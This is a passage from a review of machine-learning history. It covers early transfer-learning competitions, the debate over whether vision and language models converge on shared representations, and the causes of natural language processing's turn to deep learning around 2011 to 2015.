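Contestants submitted only a representation of 4,096 test examples, without seeing their labels. The organisers then trained a simple linear classifier on that representation, using between 1 and 64 labelled examples, and measured the area under the ROC curve each time. They averaged these results, giving most weight to the smallest numbers of labelled examples, and rescaled the average so that guessing scored 0 and perfect prediction scored 1. A team could score well only if its representation made new categories easy to learn from a few examples.

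In the first phase, teams had no labels. Fabio Aiolli won with a kernel method, which describes examples by their similarity to each other. He built the similarity measure through a series of transformations, guided by scores from the contest website, and did not use the large development sets. The runner-up used principal component analysis, a standard linear method for compressing data, followed by K-means clustering. LISA, the team from Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, came fourth with deep learning.

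In the second phase, teams also received labels for some of the categories outside the test. LISA won, although Aiolli did not take part and only eight teams entered the final ranking:

| Data | LISA, first phase | LISA, second phase | Best rival, second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic handwriting | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.197 |
| Videos | 0.806 | 0.862 | 0.753 |
| Small photographs | 0.473 | 0.503 | 0.499 |
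| Ecology | 0.476 | 0.565 | 0.593 |
| News articles | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.844 |

The deep-learning team led on handwriting, video and photographs, but K-means clustering did best on the news articles. A method based on random forests, which average many decision trees, did best on the ecological measurements, the dataset most like an ordinary table. The pattern within this one competition was already similar to the one across the whole field.

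*Unsupervised and Transfer Learning Challenge*, the LISA team's own description, explains that the team stacked several kinds of one-layer unsupervised learner and adapted the stack to each dataset, so the features for photographs played no part in the results for text. Guyon and colleagues add that contestants used the extra labels only to choose between representations they had learned without labels, not to learn features. The organisers concluded that most of the benefit of transfer came from choosing better representations.

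The second competition, run by the organisers of the NIPS workshop *Challenges in Learning Hierarchical Models*, tested transfer more directly. Entrants had to recognise 10 new categories from just 120 labelled photographs in total. They also had 100,000 unlabelled photographs and 50,000 labelled photographs in 100 other categories. *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) describes the winning system, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal. The system represented each image patch as a combination of a few learned patterns and passed the pooled result to a linear classifier. It was right 48.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 10%.

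The winners used none of the 50,000 labels. They had tried some techniques for transferring what the labels taught, but the version without those techniques did best at predicting the category of each of the 120 labelled photographs from the other 119. The result therefore shows the value of unlabelled photographs, as in ordinary semi-supervised learning, but not that knowledge of 100 categories helped with 10 others. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014) later improved on 48.6% with a deep network that first learned to classify the 100 labelled categories.

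The better evidence for reusable features came after the review's first version, from networks trained on ImageNet. Work on product reviews and on speech in several languages also gave good evidence. In all these cases the features were reused on the same kind of data, and they were less useful when the new task was less like the old one.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Researchers could not use the 2012 results to test whether models trained on different kinds of data arrive at a similar internal structure, called a shared representation. To compare two networks, they need inputs that correspond, such as a photograph and its caption, and there were no photographs to match the telephone calls.

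*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a model that learns enough from either will recover a representation of that world.

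Their measure takes a set of paired items and asks whether two models agree about which items are similar. For each item *i*, it finds the *k* nearest neighbours in each model's representation, *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*), and computes

agreement = the average over all *i* of (number of items in both *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*)) / *k*.

If a photograph of a lighthouse has ten nearest neighbours among the photographs, and its caption has ten among the captions, then three photograph-caption pairs appearing in both sets give an agreement of 0.3. The two models can have different numbers of features, because the measure compares only the neighbours.

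Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different designs and training data. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other much more than the weak ones did. They then compared language models with vision models on photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the items it represented as similar matched those the vision models represented as similar. They suggest that models which must solve more tasks have fewer suitable representations to choose from, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They also acknowledge that models of different senses may never become identical, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

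Agreement was low in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment with 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, and found an agreement of 0.135 between one language model and one vision model. On average, the two models shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

Some measured similarity has nothing to do with the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that measures that compare all the similarities in a dataset at once give positive scores even to unrelated representations. The spurious score grows with the number of features relative to the number of examples, so larger models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which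 favours models with more layers. To correct for this, the three researchers shuffle the pairs many times, so that photographs no longer match their captions, and find a threshold *τ* that shuffled scores seldom exceed. The corrected score is

max(0, *s* − *τ*) / (highest possible score − *τ*).

A hypothetical raw score of 0.40, with a threshold of 0.30 and a maximum of 1, gives a corrected score of 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14. The correction largely removed the trend towards global similarity, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

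Models can also be similar because they share an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, and trained ones had 0.612. Training made the models less similar on this measure, so much of the similarity between language models may come from their common Transformer design.

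Koepke and colleagues tested whether vision and language models agree on fine details. In a collection of 1,024 image-text pairs, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. In a collection of millions, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, whereas a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs and still compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each item, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an agreement of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, and comparing that many neighbours measures agreement on broad categories rather than fine distinctions.

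They also repeated the comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the trend Huh and colleagues found, and their agreement with the vision model levelled off. Longer captions improved the match at first, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference.

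The dispute is partly about measurement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement about which items are related from agreement about how far apart they are. Two models can agree on every nearest neighbour and still disagree about distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compare the competing studies and argue that the conclusions differ because some tests are stricter than others. In their analysis, the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend when applied to the highest score over all layers. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, but with fixed layers the corrected trend stayed positive. They also attribute at least part of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' experiment to the larger collection, where an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it.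 They consider global convergence an open question.

The evidence supports only the claim that models of images and text agree about broad categories, which is far from sharing a single representation. This agreement may partly reflect that people chose both the photographs and the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does not by itself show that two models represent the same reality, and that evidence of what models can do with their representations is also needed. Huh and colleagues found that language models more similar to vision models scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics. But larger and better-trained models tend both to be more similar to vision models and to score higher on these tests, so the correlation cannot show that the similarity itself helps.

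## Why researchers moved into language

In 2011 and 2012, learned representations produced their smallest gains in written language. Neural network specialists nevertheless began working on language, and language specialists adopted their methods. By 2015 the change was clear at the field's main conferences.

### The events of 2011 to 2015

A few people had applied neural networks to language much earlier. Manning recalls that a fellow student, Whitney Tabor, trained a recurrent network with two hidden layers in 1994 to model how "kind of" came to mean "somewhat". Bengio's group published its neural language model in 2003, and Collobert and Weston presented their network in 2008. But *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews and publication counts, reports that neural networks were out of favour by the early 2000s,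 largely because they were hard to train.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 2011 | Andrew Ng tells vision researchers that learned features could replace hand-designed ones in vision, audio and text |
| 2011 | SENNA and the first recursive networks for paraphrases and sentiment appear; Google founds Google Brain, a deep-learning laboratory |
| December 2012 | The Toronto group presents its ImageNet network at the NIPS conference |
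| 2013 | Google releases word2vec; Facebook hires Yann LeCun to start an AI laboratory; LeCun, Bengio and others found the ICLR conference |
| 2014 | Several groups translate with a single network; Google buys the AI company DeepMind |
| November 2014 | Geoffrey Hinton predicts rapid progress on text and video |
| 2015 | Deep learning floods the main language conferences |

The company dates come from Koch and Peterson. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave deep learning its own venue. Within a few years it ranked with the two older leading machine learning conferences, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026).

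In one of the predictions Manning collected, Hinton named text and video as the most exciting areas of the next five years during a question session on Reddit. He said he would be disappointed if, by then, no program could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened, and he expected a translating chip small enough to fit in an ear. LeCun called natural language understanding "the next big step for Deep Learning". Manning dates this remark to June 2015, at the opening of Facebook's Paris laboratory, but the *Wired* article he cites is from December 2014, so LeCun probably made it about six months earlier. At a 2015 workshop in Lille, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared language processing to a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, "waiting to be flattened".

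In 2015 Manning, who gave that year's presidential address of the Association for Computational Linguistics, wrote that deep learning had been reaching the field for several years but had now hit it with the force of a tsunami. That was one researcher's impression, but Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers AI researchers published on each family of methods from 1993 to 2018. They found that work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly level. If both dates are right, language processing followed AI research as a whole by about two years.

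### Results, and the analogy with speech and vision

The timing of the move into language doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that good results persuaded researchers. By 2013, neural networks had clearly improved language models for speech recognition, and they had become better at classifying opinions in reviews of one product after training on reviews of another. But on most standard tests of written text, they had only matched older methods. The translation networks of 2014 gave more reason for optimism, but they came only a year before the surge, when the move was already under way.

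Deep learning's success in other fields probably drew researchers into language. The growth that Koch and Peterson measured began the year after the ImageNet result. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" around deep learning and thinks it took striking results on a widely understood test to start changing minds. Researchers who had seen learned features replace hand-designed ones in speech and then in images could easily conclude that the same would happen in text, where features were also hand-designed. Lawrence's comparison of language processing to a rabbit in deep learning's headlights depends on that expectation.

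Researchers could argue by analogy that deep learning would work in language because it had worked in speech and image recognition. Such an argument can persuade people before there is evidence for its conclusion, which would explain why small gains in language did not put them off. Almost every ImageNet contestant had switched to deep learning by 2014, so even cautious researchers had a reason to learn the new techniques early, in case the same happened in language.

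The pioneers already had a general argument for learned representations, and text was an obvious place to apply it. The analogy with speech and vision cannot explain their move into language, because Bengio's language model and Collobert and Weston's network came before deep networks had won anything important in those fields, and Ng gave his talk well before the ImageNet result. Others found language attractive for its own sake. In September 2014 Michael Jordan, who doubted deep learning's results in language, was asked how he would spend a billion dollars on research. He chose a NASA-sized programme on natural language processing, because he thought the subject went to the core of what thought is and had practical value.

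### Graphics processors and company money

Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over because it could exploit large datasets and faster computers better than its rivals, not because of any major intellectual advance. They describe the ImageNet network as nearly identical in design to one LeCun built in 1989. It was much larger, and graphics processors made it possible to train. Ng and his students had shown in the late 2000s how much these chips could speed up neural networks.

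The lack of suitable graphics processors explains why the revival of neural networks did not happen in 1995. Their later arrival does little to explain why researchers turned to language, because anyone could buy them. Word2vec, among the most influential language work of the period, ran on ordinary processors. Graphics processors mattered more from 2014, when researchers began training large translation networks.

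Company money arrived at about the time researchers were moving into language. Google and Facebook, which both depend on text in searches, messages and advertisements, set up their laboratories between 2011 and 2013. Collobert and Weston did their early work at a company, NEC, and word2vec and the first of the large translation networks came from Google. But the recursive networks came from Stanford, and attention came from Bengio's university laboratory in Montreal. Koch and Peterson point out that companies stayed connected to universities by publishing papers and releasing data and code, which kept academics working on questions that interested the companies.

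LeCun was running Facebook's AI research when he predicted that language would come next. He was therefore also describing what a very large employer intended to pay for, and such a forecast can help to bring about what it predicts.

The role of money in the move into language is hard to judge. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than 6 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's parent company) spent at least 20 billion. Those figures date from long after the move, and Koch and Peterson give no comparable figures for 2013.

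### Downloadable vectors and the "software lottery"

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 26 language-processing researchers. About 69% of them worked in universities and the rest in industry. A group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University conducted the interviews between November 2022 and May 2023, and two or more of its members coded the transcripts for recurring themes. The group then checked the interviewees' accounts against citations, authorship and vocabulary in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers.

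One theme was software. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had used the term "hardware lottery" for the way an idea's success depends partly on whether it suits the available chips. Gururaja and colleagues describe a similar "software lottery". Once many people share a programming toolkit, the methods it supports become easy to try, and everything else becomes relatively harder. One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Another remembered spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. Some said that new students who once needed six months to get started now needed a few weeks.

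But the toolkits came too late to start the move into language. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, the language toolkits DyNet and AllenNLP followed in 2017 and 2018, and the paper describing PyTorch, now the dominant toolkit, appeared in 2019. The toolkits can explain why neural methods spread so quickly and became so uniform after 2015.

Word vectors fit the earlier dates. Researchers could add them to an existing program, as Turian and colleagues had done by 2010, and word2vec made good vectors easy to produce in 2013. Manning wrote in 2015 that a great many papers were improving systems in this way, so word vectors made up a good part of what he called a tsunami. They stayed popular, and 21% of papers in the Anthology in 2019 cited GloVe, a set of word vectors that Stanford released in 2014.

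### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a task with a fixed dataset and a score, so that anyone can compare methods. Koch and Peterson trace the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had grown wary of funding speech recognition. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed that teams compete for grants by transcribing recordings they had not heard before. The first competition, in 1987, had two entrants. A hidden Markov model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, then won decisively the next year, when five more teams joined. The scores settled a years-long dispute with linguists, who had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

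Benchmarks then spread to language processing and vision, making it easy for outsiders to enter these fields. Collobert and Weston could work on four standard language tasks without designing linguistic features. The data and the scores to beat were already published. A vision or speech researcher could do the same.

Benchmarks were nearly 25 years old by 2011, so they cannot by themselves explain why things changed then. For most of that time they had supported a variety of methods that were popular at different times, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models. Some of Gururaja's interviewees even thought benchmarks had held neural networks back, because funders would not support ideas that did not score well at once. Koch and Peterson claim that benchmarks created the conditions for deep learning, because once accuracy counted above everything else, a method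 that gained accuracy from more data and computing had a decisive advantage, whatever its other faults. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other, since large networks are so hard to interpret that a score became almost the only practical way to judge them.

Networks had no such advantage on the early language benchmarks, though. The argument fits ImageNet and language after 2018 well, but not the paraphrase benchmarks in 2011.

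### Trying a new method on every task

Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described a cycle that could explain the move into language. After a key paper, a wave of researchers applies its method to one task after another, which interviewees called "land grab stuff" and "picking the low-hanging fruit". The work is quick and likely to succeed, and the first paper on a task gets the citations. One interviewee joked that they could find their own work of this kind by sorting their papers from most to least cited. When the easy applications run out, researchers turn to the method's weaknesses, such as its bias or its need for large amounts of data, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. Gururaja and colleagues call the two phases "exploit" and "explore".

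In the first phase, researchers can publish without a large gain. Matching the best system on a new task is enough because nobody has tried the network there before, and this describes many of the language papers from 2011 to 2014. The interviewees, however, were mostly describing later waves. One with a background in computer vision compared the rush after BERT to the rush after ImageNet, when every other paper seemed to adapt the same network to a new dataset. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the Anthology cited BERT, although citing it does not mean using it.

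Glenski and Volkova (2021), in *Identifying Causal Influences on Publication Trends and Behavior*, looked for such cycles in individual authors' publications between 2014 and 2019. They tracked 50 subjects, such as translation or word2vec, and used several statistical methods to estimate how publishing on one affected what an author published on later. Publishing on a subject tended to make an author drop it soon afterwards, as one would expect if researchers were following a series of fashions. Authors who took up bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions, tended to stop publishing on ordinary LSTMs. But the methods disagreed about the size of this effect. For 2019, one method estimated it at −0.03, close to zero, and another at 0.77.

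### Counting causes in 55,000 papers

Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, tried to measure what drives the field. They took 55,366 papers published between 1979 and 2022 and trained programs to pick out every mention of a task, a dataset, a method or a metric (a way of scoring, such as BLEU). They then predicted the number of different tasks in each year's papers from the numbers of tasks, datasets, methods and metrics that had appeared up to then. A larger coefficient means a stronger association:

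| Counted in earlier papers | 1990–2002 | 2003–2017 | 2018–2022 | Whole period, 1979–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | 2.86 | 7.00 | 1.79 | 2.92 |
| Datasets | 0.89 | 6.26 | 3.38 | 1.07 |
| Tasks | 0.82 | 5.37 | 1.47 | 3.50 |
| Metrics | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

They conclude that tasks and methods are the main drivers, followed by datasets, and that metrics matter very little. This need not contradict Koch and Peterson, because a benchmark includes a dataset as well as a metric, and datasets matter almost as much as methods in the period that includes the move to neural networks. The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all these counts grew along with the field, and quantities that grow together predict one another well whatever the cause.

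A second analysis, covering 16 tasks, identified the dataset, method or related task that most influenced changes in each task's share of papers. For 2003 to 2017, the main influence was a neural method in only two tasks, language modelling and dialogue. In semantic role labelling, Collobert and Weston's showcase task, it was still the support vector machine. For 2018 to 2022, neural methods were the main influence in eight tasks. This agrees with the scores, which rose sharply only after 2018, and suggests that the surge Manning saw in 2015 had not yet reached most of the field's older problems.

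The first of these periods lasts 15 years and includes both the heyday of statistical methods and the arrival of neural ones, so it can't show more precisely when the change happened. The measure of influence is also based on how often words occur in the same sentence, so a method that researchers adopt for some other reason, such as a company's interest, will still look like the cause.

### Who changed direction

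Bao and colleagues followed people instead of topics. They identified 5,359 scientists who had published at the machine-learning conferences ICML or NIPS between 2003 and 2012, and traced their papers there until 2022. For each scientist and year, a language model compared the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of the earlier ones and gave a similarity from 0 to 100. A high number means that the scientist persisted with the same kind of work. Impact was the average citation rank of the year's papers among all papers at the same conference that year, also from 0 to 100. The model was

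impact = *β*₁ × similarity + *β*₂ × similarity × *D* + controls + a constant for each scientist + a constant for each year,

where *D* is 0 before 2013 and 1 from then on. The controls cover earlier performance and the number, standing and familiarity of co-authors. The constants mean that the model compares each scientist with the same person in other years.

Before 2013, persistence made no detectable difference to impact. Afterwards, the model predicts that a scientist whose similarity is 10 points higher in one year than in another, with everything else equal, will publish about 0.28 more papers that year and have a citation rank 1.77 points lower. Prolific scientists and long-standing teams changed direction least, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

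The penalty for persistence is modest and may not be causal, since persistent scientists might have been working on subjects that went out of fashion. When Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. When they matched 926 pairs of scientists with similar records before 2013, the more persistent scientists ranked about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

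The citation penalty for staying with older methods was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew afterwards. Citations therefore cannot have persuaded researchers to change by 2015, because changing had not yet made them better cited. The study covers machine-learning conferences, so it does not show who moved into language. But if the researchers with the least invested in older methods changed most easily in machine learning, the same may have been true in language processing.

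### Causes that arrived together

Benchmarks and graphics processors were available too early to have triggered the 2015 surge, and toolkits and citation rewards came too late. The remaining candidates are the ImageNet result, the company laboratories, word2vec and neural translation. All four arrived between 2011 and 2014, and any of them would be expected to produce a surge in 2015.

These influences are also hard to separate because each helped to bring about the others. Success in speech and vision drew in companies, which funded word2vec and large translation networks that language researchers could then adopt. Dates alone cannot show how much each influence mattered. That would require comparing people who were exposed to one influence but not another, such as language groups that used word vectors but had no ties to industry. Pramanick and colleagues left funding and affiliation out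 of their analysis. Glenski and Volkova found signs that large research programmes affected what people published, but they present this only as a possibility.

Interviews can reveal researchers' motives, which publication records cannot. But Gururaja's interviewees were recalling events from about ten years earlier, some of them in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when it was easy to see the whole history as leading to it. Most were at Western institutions, all had at least three publications in the field, and the sample leaves out people who quit the field because of the change.

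Large gains can explain the second wave of researchers moving into language, after 2018, but not the first, because in 2013 people were only expecting such gains. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, found that the share of papers mentioning language models at leading language conferences rose from 35% in mid-2020 to 84% at the end of 2023. By then the models were plainly better than anything else.

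### Fashion, monoculture and the linguists

Many researchers disliked the result, which Koch and Peterson call a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which is productive but leaves little variety. They argue that because accuracy was what counted, the safest career choice was to slightly improve the current best network. One of Gururaja's interviewees said that when a technique shows promise "everything else gets abandoned". Another described colleagues from linguistics departments who left the field because its focus on machine learning alienated them.

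Some machine learning researchers also made this complaint. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could make networks work without understanding why. LeCun replied that rejecting effective methods because no theory explained them was like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

Researchers still disagree about benchmarks. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) object to computational linguistics' growing obsession with tables of scores, which they consider scientifically irrelevant and harmful to the environment. *Position* (2026) argues that the unit of scientific value should be the idea, and notes that changing the test set or random starting point can shift scores by more than a reported gain. In contrast, *The Emerging Science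 of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says they worked even though, by the rules of statistics, they should not have.

Manning's reaction in 2015 was "Don't panic". He thought it wonderful that the most influential people in machine learning had chosen to work on language, and he was sure its particular difficulties would still need people who understood language. He worried that his colleagues would chase scores, adding word vectors to gain a couple of per cent and neglecting questions about how language works.

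Norbert Hornstein is a linguist in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, who holds that people are born with a capacity specific to language. In *Never thought I would say this*, a 2015 post on the blog Faculty of Language, Hornstein bet that general-purpose learning would fail on language unless its designers built in knowledge of linguistic structure. He predicted that until they did, deep-learning researchers would ignore the problem, narrow it, or keep promising a solution in five years. One commenter doubted this, finding it hard to imagine that a system with specific insights from Chomsky's theory would outperform a massive "dumb" network.

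The reader's guess has held up better, since BERT and later models have no grammar built in and overtook systems that relied on parsers. A harder test, proposed in another comment, was to learn language as a child does, without labels and from something like 30 million words instead of 30 billion. BERT learned from billions of words, and its successors have used far more.
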